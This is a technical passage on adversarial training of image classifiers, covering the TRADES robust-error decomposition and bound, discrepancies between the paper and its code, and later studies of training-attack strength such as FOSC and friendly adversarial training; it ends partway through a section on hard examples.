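The robust error is the sum of the natural error and the boundary error. If the network misclassifies the clean input, the input belongs to the natural error, and it also counts towards the robust error because a perturbation of zero is within the budget. If the network classifies the clean input correctly, the input counts towards the robust error only when some $X'$ within $\varepsilon$ of it gets the opposite label. The decision boundary then runs within $\varepsilon$ of the input, so the input belongs to the boundary error. Conversely, if a correctly classified input lies within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, the network misclassifies some perturbed version of it, so it counts towards the robust error. No input belongs to both groups, so the sum counts each input only once.

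The wide PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20. Its measured robust error of 54.2% is the sum of 12.7% natural error and 41.5% boundary error, so most of its failures under attack were on images it classified correctly without the perturbation.

### A distribution where the two errors conflict

Zhang and colleagues constructed a toy distribution to show that reducing one of these errors can increase the other. Inputs are uniform from 0 to 1, and the label flips every $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on.

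The Bayes classifier, which always predicts the more probable label, makes no natural errors here. But each of its intervals is only $\varepsilon$ wide, so every input is within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, and an attacker can change every prediction. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, but it has no boundary to cross:

| | Bayes classifier | Always "positive" |
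|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0 | 1/2 |
| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |

On this distribution, the Bayes classifier has the lowest possible natural error and the constant classifier has the lowest possible robust error, but no classifier achieves both.

The toy distribution proves that a conflict can exist, but it models photographs poorly. Moving the input from 0.03 to 0.11 changes its true label, so the Bayes classifier is right to change its answer, yet the robust error counts that change as a mistake. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) objected in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that researchers choose image perturbations precisely so that people do not notice them. A person is then a classifier that is both accurate and robust, so the conflict should disappear with unlimited data. On CIFAR-10, they found that adversarial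 training reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew. The identity itself holds for any data.

### Classification-calibrated losses

Neither error is usable as a training loss. Each input contributes either 0 or 1, so a small change to the weights usually leaves the error the same, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training needs a smoother substitute, or surrogate, $\phi(\alpha)$, where $\alpha = f(x)Y$ is large and positive when the network is confidently right.

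A reasonable surrogate should favour the same prediction as the 0–1 count. Suppose an input is positive with probability $\eta$. A score of $\alpha$ then has the expected loss

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

Let $H(\eta)$ be the lowest value of this expected loss over all scores, and $H^-(\eta)$ the lowest value over scores that do not have the sign of the more probable label, including zero. The surrogate is classification-calibrated if $H^-(\eta) > H(\eta)$ whenever $\eta \ne 1/2$, which means that predicting the less probable label always gives an expected loss above the minimum.

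The hinge loss, $\phi(\alpha) = \max(1-\alpha, 0)$, passes this test. With $\eta = 0.8$, the best score is 1, and its expected loss is $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. Among scores that are zero or negative, the best is 0, with an expected loss of 1, so the wrong sign raises the expected loss by at least 0.6.

A function $\psi(\theta)$ records this penalty, with $\theta = 2\eta - 1$ as a measure of how one-sided the label is. (Formally, $\psi$ is the largest convex function that never exceeds the penalty.) Zhang and colleagues list four examples:

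| Loss | φ(α) | ψ(θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(1-\alpha, 0)$ | $\theta$ |
| Sigmoid | $1-\tanh(\alpha)$ | $\theta$ |
| Exponential | $e^{-\alpha}$ | $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ |
| Logistic | $\log_2(1+e^{-\alpha})$ | $\tfrac12(1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)+\tfrac12(1+\theta)\log_2(1+\theta)$ |

The logistic loss is two-class cross-entropy, measured in bits.

Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe proved in 2006 that $\psi$ converts a bound on the surrogate into a bound on the error. Write $R_\phi$ for the average surrogate loss, and a star for the lowest value that any classifier can reach. Then

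$$R_{\text{nat}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \le \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big)$$

The strength of this guarantee depends on the loss. If the hinge loss is within 0.1 of its minimum, the natural error is within 10 percentage points of its own minimum. If the logistic loss is within 0.1 bits of its minimum, the natural error is guaranteed only to be within about 37 points.

### The upper bound

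Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues extends the 2006 inequality to robust error. For a non-negative, classification-calibrated $\phi$ with $\phi(0) \ge 1$, any classifier $f$, any distribution and any $\lambda > 0$,

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \le \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)$$

The proof takes five steps:

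1. By the identity, the left-hand side equals $(R_{\text{nat}} - R^*_{\text{nat}}) + R_{\text{bdy}}$.
2. The 2006 inequality bounds the part in brackets by the $\psi^{-1}$ term.
3. The boundary error counts only correctly classified inputs near the boundary. Counting *all* inputs near the boundary can only increase it.
4. An input is near the boundary exactly when some allowed $X'$ has a score of the opposite sign (or zero), that is, when $f(X)f(X') \le 0$. Dividing by a positive $\lambda$ does not change the sign.
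5. Since $\phi$ is at least 1 when its argument is zero or negative, it is at least as large as the 0–1 count.

(The last step needs $\phi$ to be at least 1 for all negative arguments, and not only at zero. All four losses in the table meet this condition because they decrease as $\alpha$ grows.)

Step 3 removes the label from the second term, which then compares the network's score on $X$ with its score on $X'$. The term can therefore penalise instability on unlabelled images too. But removing the label also means that a misclassified input near the boundary counts twice, once in each term.

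### How tight the bound is

Theorem 3.2 implies that if $\phi$ also tends to zero for large arguments, no smaller bound built from the same two terms can hold for every distribution and every classifier. For any excess robust error $\theta$ between 0 and 1, there are a distribution, a classifier and a $\lambda$ that make the two sides of the bound arbitrarily close.

However, Zhang and colleagues construct a rather special case in the proof, in which all the data sit on two points. The best classifier labels both points positive, while $f$ labels every input negative. Since $f$ has no decision boundary, its boundary error is zero and all of its robust error is natural error. They choose $\lambda$ so small that the second term almost vanishes. This shows that the $\psi^{-1}$ term cannot be improved, but it hardly tests the term that TRADES adds.

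A bound that is tight in the worst case can also be loose for a given trained network. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a small network with the hinge loss to distinguish 1s from 3s in MNIST, with a budget of 0.1. The two sides of the bound differed by 0.0059 to 0.0068, which they described as very small. But robust accuracy on this task exceeded 99%, and the robust error was itself only 0.0057 to 0.0066, so the bound was about twice the error it bounded.

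A low value of the bound would be useful even if the bound were loose. But minimizing the TRADES loss doesn't always lead to the most robust classifier available, according to Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023) in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*. They point out that the 2019 guarantee covers only two classes and assumes that $f$ can be any function, whereas training chooses from a restricted family. Their counterexample uses linear classifiers in the plane with weight vectors of length 1 and an l2 budget of 0.1.

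The data are four points, two of them on the vertical axis at heights of +0.109 and −0.109. The other two have the same heights but are almost 1 away from the axis, on opposite sides. The label depends only on height, so a classifier that uses only height puts every point 0.109 from the boundary, just beyond the budget, and has zero robust error. But if the outer points make up nearly all of the data, the TRADES loss is lowest for a classifier whose weights point almost straight at them. This classifier puts the outer points 1 from the boundary and the inner points only about 0.012 from it. The inner points are still classified correctly, but they are no longer robust.

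In this example, the damage affects only the rare points. The example doesn't favor PGD training over TRADES, because PGD training's cross-entropy loss lacks the same guarantee. Awasthi and colleagues also designed a loss that finds the right classifier in this example. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-70-16, it reached 57.46% accuracy under AutoAttack and 86.63% clean accuracy, compared with 57.05% and 85.34% for a carefully tuned TRADES. The missing guarantee therefore seems to reduce robustness only slightly in practice.

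### From the theorem to a training loss

For two classes, Zhang and colleagues propose to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

This objective already differs from the theorem, because "Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" leaves out $\psi^{-1}$ for simplicity and relies on $\lambda$ to make up for it. The omission changes nothing for the hinge loss, where $\psi$ is the identity, but the distortion can be large for cross-entropy, as the 37-point example shows.

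To handle several classes, Zhang and colleagues replaced $\phi$ with cross-entropy between probability vectors, which they presented as a heuristic. They also moved $\lambda$ from inside the loss to outside it, where it divides the whole second term. Later papers write the weight as $\beta = 1/\lambda$. If moving $\lambda$ were the only change, the bound would still hold for any $\beta$ of at least 1, because multiplying the second term by $\beta$ would not reduce it. In their code's documentation, Zhang and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 10. Larger values make the network more robust but less accurate.

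The theorem also requires the exact maximum over $X'$, which PGD only approximates from below. TRADES therefore depends on the strength of its training attack, as PGD training does. Zhang and colleagues noted that a more exhaustive search should give a better defence.

### The algorithm

With $p(x)$ for the vector of class probabilities on the image $x$, the TRADES objective in its usual form is

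$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(x,y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big]$$

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ten attack steps of size 0.007. One round of training on an image goes as follows:

1. Compute the prediction $p$ on the clean image.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every colour value.
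3. Compute the prediction $q$ on the perturbed image, and the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ with respect to that image.
4. Move each value by 0.007 in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clip it to within 0.031 of the original and to the valid range.
5. Repeat lines 3 and 4 until there have been ten steps.
6. Update the weights to reduce the clean cross-entropy plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $p$ and the final $q$.

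The noise in line 2 is needed because the attack cannot start at the clean image. The gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ with respect to the logits behind $q$ is $q - p$. At the clean image the two predictions are equal, so the gradient and its sign are both zero, and the image would never move. The noise is about a quarter of one level on the 0–255 scale, far too little to fool the network, but it makes the gradient slightly nonzero, and the sign function turns that tiny gradient into a full step of 0.007.

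PGD training does not have this problem. The gradient of cross-entropy to the true label is $q$ minus a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, which is zero only if the network assigns probability 1 to the true class.

### Cross-entropy in the paper, KL divergence in the code

The 2019 paper writes the second term as a cross-entropy between the clean and perturbed predictions, and Awasthi and colleagues follow it. The released code uses the KL divergence. The two are related by

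$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

The part in brackets is the entropy of the clean prediction, which measures how uncertain that prediction is. It does not depend on the perturbed image, so it is constant during the attack, when the weights are fixed. Both versions therefore have the same gradient and lead to the same perturbation.

During the weight update, the clean prediction changes too, so its entropy is no longer constant. Unlike the KL version, the cross-entropy version includes this entropy in the loss, with the same weight $\beta$ as the KL part, so minimizing the loss also pushes the network towards confident clean predictions.

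Take an image whose clean prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with the true class first, and whose perturbed prediction is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The KL divergence is

$$0.7\log\tfrac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\log\tfrac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.1} = 0.2085$$

The entropy of the clean prediction is 0.802, so the cross-entropy is 1.010. The gradient with respect to the clean logit of the true class is +0.246 for the KL divergence and −0.066 for the cross-entropy. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the KL term lowers this logit, bringing it closer to the perturbed one, while the cross-entropy term raises it.

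The two versions also differ in whether they give the upper bound on the boundary error that the theorem needs. Suppose there are two classes, and a perturbation changes the prediction from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51). The predicted label has flipped, so the input counts fully towards the boundary error. The cross-entropy is 1.001 bits, and for two classes it is always at least 1 bit when the label flips, as the proof requires. The KL divergence is only about 0.001, so it is not an upper bound on the boundary error, and the usual implementation of TRADES departs from the theory here as well.

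### The direction of the divergence

Papers write the KL term both ways round, as $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))$ and as $\mathrm{KL}(p(x')\,\|\,p(x))$. The code is a likely source of the confusion. Torchattacks, a library of attacks that includes a reimplementation of this one, passes the perturbed prediction to the loss function first and the clean prediction second. But PyTorch's *KLDivLoss*, the function it calls, treats its first argument as the model's output and its second as the target, and computes

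$$\text{target} \times \log\frac{\text{target}}{\text{output}}$$

With the clean prediction as the target, this is $\mathrm{KL}(\text{clean}\,\|\,\text{perturbed})$, the reverse of the order in which the arguments appear.

Zhang and colleagues remarked that one can swap the two predictions in the second term. Swapping them changes the loss. In the three-class example, the divergence becomes 0.234 instead of 0.2085. The difference is larger when the attack succeeds completely. If a two-class prediction moves from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.001, 0.999), the divergence is 4.22 with the clean prediction first and 1.20 with the perturbed one first. The code puts the clean prediction first, so its divergence grows without limit as the perturbed probability of the original class approaches zero.

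### Comparison with PGD training

| | PGD adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the attack | Random point in the budget | Clean image plus slight noise |
| Attack maximizes | Cross-entropy to the true label | KL divergence from the clean prediction |
| Loss on the clean image | None | Cross-entropy to the true label |
| Loss on the perturbed image | Cross-entropy to the true label | β × KL divergence from the clean prediction |
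| Where the label enters | Attack and update | Clean term of the update only |

The objectives are more alike than the table suggests. With $y$ for the true class, one can split the PGD training loss as well:

$$-\log q_y = -\log p_y + \log\frac{p_y}{q_y}$$

The first part is the clean cross-entropy, which TRADES also uses. The rest measures how much the perturbation reduces the probability of the true class. TRADES replaces this second part with $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which averages the same log ratio over all classes, weighted by the clean prediction.

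For the three-class example, the PGD training loss is $-\log 0.4 = 0.916$, of which 0.357 is clean cross-entropy and about 0.560 is the effect of the perturbation. With $\beta = 6$, the TRADES loss on the same pair of predictions is

$$0.357 + 6 \times 0.2085 = 1.608$$

The perturbation accounts for 61% of the PGD training loss and 78% of the TRADES loss. These proportions are more informative than the totals, which are not comparable because $\beta$ scales only one of them. The averaged ratio is smaller than the ratio for the true class because the second class became more probable and contributes a negative amount, but the weight of 6 more than offsets this.

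If the network assigns probability 1 to the correct class on the clean image, the clean term is zero, the KL divergence reduces to $-\log q_y$, and the TRADES loss is exactly $\beta$ times the PGD training loss. The two methods therefore differ most on clean images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence.

When the model misclassifies an image and predicts (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both before and after the attack, the KL term is zero, so the TRADES loss is just the clean term, $-\log 0.1 = 2.303$. The PGD training loss is also 2.303. In the identity, this image adds to the natural error and not to the boundary error.

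The two losses respond differently when the network starts to correct this mistake. Suppose an update improves the clean prediction to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) but leaves the perturbed prediction at (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The PGD training loss stays at 2.303. The clean term of TRADES falls to 0.511, but the KL divergence rises from zero to 0.781, so the total with $\beta = 6$ rises to 5.20. TRADES with a large $\beta$ thus penalizes the network for correcting a clean prediction unless the correction also holds under attack, which is one way a high $\beta$ can reduce clean accuracy.

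### Results in 2019

Zhang and colleagues compared TRADES with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using a budget of 0.031 and PGD-20 with steps of 0.003:

| Training method | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, network of Mądry and colleagues | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| PGD training, repeated by Zhang and colleagues | 85.49% | 47.66% |
| Cross-entropy on both clean and PGD examples | 85.25% | 45.89% |
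| Stability training | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

(Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8% under PGD-20 for their network, with slightly different attack settings.)

With $\beta = 6$, TRADES had 9.6 points higher robust accuracy than the original PGD-trained network and 2.4 points lower clean accuracy. Natural error rose from 12.7% to 15.1%, and measured boundary error fell from 40.3% to 28.3%. With $\beta = 1$, TRADES was slightly better than the original network in both robust and clean accuracy.

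The original network is an imperfect baseline because its training attack also differed, using seven steps rather than ten. A fairer baseline is the network trained on the cross-entropy of both clean and PGD examples, an updated version of the mixed loss of Kurakin and colleagues. It had the same architecture, batch size, learning rate and attack steps as the TRADES network and almost the same clean accuracy, but its accuracy under PGD-20 was 10.7 points lower. This suggests that much of the gain came from the KL term and not merely from adding clean images, although each row of the table is for a single trained network.

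The most striking result in the table is for stability training, a 2016 method by Stephan Zheng and colleagues. It also penalizes differences between the predictions on an image and on a perturbed copy, but it perturbs the copy with random Gaussian noise instead of searching for a perturbation that changes the prediction. The trained model had almost no robustness against PGD-20. Zhang and colleagues also found that the mixed loss gave no protection against multi-step attacks when they generated its training examples with FGSM. So a penalty for unstable predictions adds little robustness unless the training attack finds perturbations that change those predictions.

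On MNIST, TRADES had no clear advantage. Against a 40-step attack with a budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 96.07%, compared with 96.01% for PGD training.

The CIFAR-10 result has held up fairly well under stronger attacks. A thousand PGD steps lowered the robust accuracy of the $\beta = 6$ network only from 56.61% to 56.43%. AutoAttack later lowered it to 53.08%, but also lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by a similar amount, so the gap of about nine points remained. Zhang and colleagues published the trained network and invited others to attack it. The lowest accuracy on their list of attack results is 52.92%, from December 2020.

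TRADES won the robust model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge out of 1,995 submissions. The competition used Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Attackers could see only the predicted labels, and the organizers tested each defence with the five best entries from the untargeted attack track. A defence's score was the average l2 size of the smallest perturbation that fooled it, and TRADES scored 11.41% higher than the runner-up. This is useful independent evidence because other teams wrote the attacks, but competing entries can differ in much more than the training loss. Adversarial examples transferred from a TRADES-trained network also won the targeted attack track.

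## How strong the training attack should be, 2019–2026

From 2019 on, several groups tested stronger training attacks and found that they are not always better, even though PGD adversarial training and TRADES both depend on an attack that gets close to the inner maximum. The groups did not all mean the same thing by "strong".

One way to strengthen an attack is to give it a larger budget $\varepsilon$, but this changes the training problem. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one did, so the worst-case loss cannot fall, and the network has to resist changes that the test may never include.

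Within a fixed budget, a stronger attack can mean one that takes more steps, converges better, or finds a higher loss. More steps don't always raise the loss: in the earlier one-dimensional example, PGD reached a loss of 0.631 after one step and 0.625 after two. An attack converges better when it ends closer to a point where no small allowed move raises the loss. The attack's goal in the min-max problem is to maximize the loss, but better convergence doesn't guarantee a higher loss, because the attack may end near a low local maximum.

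### From one step to sixteen

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, varied only the number of steps. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 PGD steps, always with a budget of 8/255, and measured how far the loss around each training image departs from a straight-line prediction:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big|\,L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)\,\big|$$

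If the loss is exactly linear within the budget, $\gamma$ is zero and FGSM finds the worst perturbation. In the one-dimensional example the prediction is off by $0.3\,\delta^2$, so $\gamma$ is 0.3.

With one or two training steps, $\gamma$ was on the order of 10. For comparison, a model that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.30, so the gradient at the clean image said almost nothing about the loss elsewhere in the budget. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ was on the order of 0.1. (Qin and colleagues searched for the maximum with a 50-step attack, so the true values may be higher.)

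They then tested the networks with a multi-targeted attack, which tries each wrong class in turn and raises its logit relative to that of the correct class:

| PGD steps in training | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the multi-targeted attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.91% | 46.03% | 46.14% |
| Clean accuracy | 84.42% | 83.67% | 87.70% | 87.20% | 86.78% |

Almost all the benefit comes from increasing the attack from two steps to four. Going from 4 to 16 steps quadruples the attack's computation, raises robust accuracy by 0.23 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.92 points. Differences this small could easily be noise. With one or two steps, even clean accuracy was three to four points lower than with four.

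Four is not a universal threshold. Qin and colleagues note that ImageNet often needs many more steps, and their own ImageNet baseline used 30. They also showed that extra steps are not the only way to keep the loss surface smooth. For every allowed $\delta$,

$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \le |\delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

so a network with a small gradient term and a small $\gamma$ has a worst-case loss close to its clean loss. They added both quantities to the training loss as penalties. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with just the $\gamma$ penalty, and two steps to estimate it, kept 44.50% accuracy under their strongest attack, where two-step adversarial training kept none.

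On ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the full penalty with two steps gave 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. At 16/255, the advantage disappeared. Both methods stayed below 7% robust accuracy, and the penalty lowered clean accuracy by about 13 points.

### Measuring convergence

Counting steps says little about where an attack ends up. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed measuring that directly with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Let $x^0$ be the clean image, $x^k$ the perturbed image after $k$ steps, and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $x^k$. Then

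$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \langle x - x^k,\; g\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product. FOSC is the further rise in loss that a linear approximation at $x^k$ predicts for the best move to any point in the budget. To evaluate it, write $x - x^k$ as $(x-x^0) - (x^k-x^0)$. Only the first part depends on $x$, and by the same argument as for FGSM, its largest contribution is $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, or $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. So for the l-infinity budget

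$$c(x^k) = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\; g\rangle$$

This is never negative. It is zero if the gradient is zero, or if every value already sits at the edge of the budget towards which its gradient points. For the one-dimensional example, with $\varepsilon = 1$:

| Point | δ | Slope | FOSC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| FGSM | 1 | −0.40 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
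| PGD, one step | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.038 | 0.631 |
| PGD, two steps | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.150 | 0.625 |
| True maximum | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.633 |

FGSM ends further from convergence than it started, and the second PGD step makes convergence worse.

FOSC can be zero at a high peak, a low peak or even a minimum of the attack's loss. For the TRADES attack, it is zero at the clean image, where the KL divergence is at its minimum, so it would indicate convergence before the attack has taken a step.

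With cross-entropy, FOSC tracked attack strength well. Wang and colleagues sorted PGD examples for a small CIFAR-10 network into 20 groups by FOSC, and the groups with lower FOSC had lower accuracy and higher loss. They also trained networks using 20-step PGD with different step sizes. Steps of $\varepsilon/2$ or $\varepsilon/4$ gave the most robust networks. Their training examples had FOSC values most concentrated near zero, although the loss distributions were almost the same for all step sizes. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 40 made little difference when the step size was fixed at $\varepsilon/6$.

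### Weak attacks early, strong attacks late

Wang and colleagues then looked at how convergence changes during training. PGD easily found well-converged examples at epoch 10 of 120, but found them much less often at epochs 60 and 100. They suspected that the network was overfitting to strong examples early on, so they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs. The final network was more robust, and the share of late-training examples with FOSC below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%.

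Their method, dynamic adversarial training, makes this change gradual. In epoch $t$, PGD stops working on an image as soon as its FOSC falls below

$$c_t = \max\big(c_{\max} - t\,c_{\max}/T',\; 0\big)$$

For CIFAR-10 they set $c_{\max}=0.5$ and $T'=100$. The threshold starts at 0.5, reaches 0.25 at epoch 50 and stays at zero for the last 20 epochs, when PGD normally runs all ten steps. The budget $\varepsilon$ never changes. They compared this with curriculum adversarial training, a 2018 method that increases the number of PGD steps over time:

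| Network | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | PGD | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| 8 layers | Curriculum | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| 8 layers | Dynamic | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Wide | PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide | Curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Wide | Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

On the wide network, the dynamic schedule gains 2.9 points under PGD-20 but only 0.5 under C&W (PGD with the Carlini and Wagner loss), and loses 2.3 points of clean accuracy. The small gain under C&W suggests that much of the PGD-20 gain is specific to the cross-entropy attack. The 8-layer result is more convincing because it shows gains in every column, though that network is far from the best of its time.

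Wang and colleagues also proved that their training converges, up to an error proportional to the FOSC value remaining after the attack. But the proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the image within the budget, and so has a single peak there. Mądry and colleagues had found many separate peaks around each image they examined.

### Friendly adversarial training

Dynamic training still ends with the strongest attack it can run. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one that developed TRADES, questioned whether the attack should keep maximizing the loss once it has fooled the network. They observed that the later steps of PGD often carry an image far across the decision boundary, into the region of another class. In a network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the internal representations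 of PGD-20 examples from the two classes were heavily mixed and so hard to separate.

Their alternative, friendly adversarial training, looks for the perturbation with the *lowest* loss among those that the network misclassifies by some margin $\rho$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L(x+\delta,y) - \min_{y'} L(x+\delta,y') \ge \rho$$

For cross-entropy, the left side of the constraint is the logarithm of the ratio of the highest class probability to the true class's probability. With $\rho = 0.1$, the predicted class must be about 10.5% more probable than the true one.

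In practice they approximate this by stopping PGD early. The attack checks the network's prediction before each step and stops $\tau$ steps after the network first misclassifies the image. If the network never misclassifies it, the attack takes all $K$ steps. Setting $\tau = K$ gives ordinary PGD. With $\tau = 0$, an image that the network already misclassifies receives no attack steps. An untrained network misclassifies most images, so training begins on nearly clean data and the attack lengthens as the network improves. Dynamic training needs a hand-set schedule to strengthen the attack gradually.

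The attack keeps the same budget here, but takes fewer steps, converges less fully and reaches a lower loss only on images where it has already succeeded. On a ResNet-18 and a small convolutional network, clean accuracy fell steadily as $\tau$ increased, while robust accuracy stopped rising at a $\tau$ of about 2.

The TRADES version takes its steps along the gradient of the KL divergence, as usual, but stops according to the true label. The label therefore enters the attack, which it does not do in ordinary TRADES. The training loss is unchanged. (The paper's pseudocode computes the cross-entropy on the perturbed image instead of the clean one, which contradicts its own formula.)

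Zhang, Xu and colleagues also trained with a budget of 16/255, while always testing at about 8/255:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Friendly, 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| Friendly TRADES, 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
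| Friendly TRADES, 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

At the standard budget, stopping the attack early raises clean accuracy by about two points and leaves robust accuracy almost unchanged. This is evidence that robustness does not require maximizing the loss on every image. Lowering $\beta$ also raises clean accuracy, but it reduces robust accuracy more. Linear interpolation between the published TRADES results for $\beta = 6$ and $\beta = 1$ gives about 53.2% accuracy under PGD-20 at a clean accuracy of 86.60%, nearly three points below friendly TRADES.

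The paper's title also claims stronger robustness, but the evidence for that is weaker. The PGD-trained baseline came from the 2017 paper, so it may differ in more than the stopping rule. The strongest attacks in the comparison were PGD-100 and C&W. It did not include AutoAttack, which had lowered the original TRADES network's score by more than three points. The C&W results are probably the better indication of how the networks would score under AutoAttack, because the C&W loss, like AutoAttack's DLR loss, compares logits directly. Under C&W, all three TRADES networks score within 0.2 points of each other.

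Early stopping made large training budgets usable. With ordinary PGD training, a ResNet-18's robust accuracy at a test budget of 8/255 rose slightly as the training budget grew, then dropped sharply beyond a training budget of 0.06 (about 15/255). Friendly training, which stops the attack early, lost much less accuracy against PGD. But against the C&W attack, both methods did poorly once the training budget exceeded about 0.075.

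### A different attack for each image or class

Friendly training varies the number of steps from image to image by a fixed rule. In *LAS-AT*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead trained a second network, called the strategy network, which takes a clean image and outputs the budget, number of steps and step size for the PGD attack on it.

The strategy network's reward combines the loss that the chosen attack causes with two measures of how the attack affects training. For these, the training procedure takes a trial weight update on the resulting example, then checks how well the updated classifier does on the clean image and against a standard ten-step PGD attack. The strategy network is therefore rewarded both for raising the loss and for producing examples from which the classifier learns something useful. Because the number of attack steps is a discrete choice with no gradient, Jia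 and colleagues trained the strategy network with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes choices more likely when they earn a high reward. They reported better robustness on three image datasets.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists this method among those that strengthen the inner maximization. That is only partly right, since the strategy network can also produce a weak attack, and Jia and colleagues expected it to do so early in training.

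Other methods set the attack's strength separately for each class, because adversarial training leaves some classes much less robust than others, even on balanced datasets. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes one such method, Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training (CFA), which adjusts each class's perturbation budget and regularization during training based on that class's robust accuracy on validation data. CFA also changes how training averages the network's weights, according to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025).

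*DAFA* (2024) gives some theoretical support for unequal budgets. It analyses a simple two-class problem and finds that training lowers the clean error of the class with the larger budget, so it recommends larger budgets for harder classes. But *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) warns that a larger budget can reduce average clean and robust accuracy. It keeps $\varepsilon$ fixed and strengthens the adversary by perturbing the network's weights as well as the image, which also improved the robustness of the worst classes.

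### Hard examples and memorization

A network may learn nothing from stronger attacks on the most difficult images, even though giving harder classes a larger budget assumes that it can learn from difficult ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They then trained WideResNet-28-10 networks with budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255. As the budget grew, the prediction error rose considerably on the 10,000 hardest images but barely changed on the 10,000 easiest.

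The network did eventually fit the hard images. After the learning rate was cut at epoch 100, robust training accuracy on them began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall. Both changes were greater with larger budgets. Training accuracy on easy images showed no such late rise, so Lee and colleagues attribute most of this robust overfitting to the hard images.

To test whether the network was memorizing, they trained with and without the 5,000 hardest images. Robust accuracy on those images reached up to 100% when they were in the training set and was 0% when they were not. Part of that contrast comes from the selection, since they had chosen images that networks tend to get wrong. A second experiment avoids this problem by testing on the ordinary test set after training on only 10,000 images:

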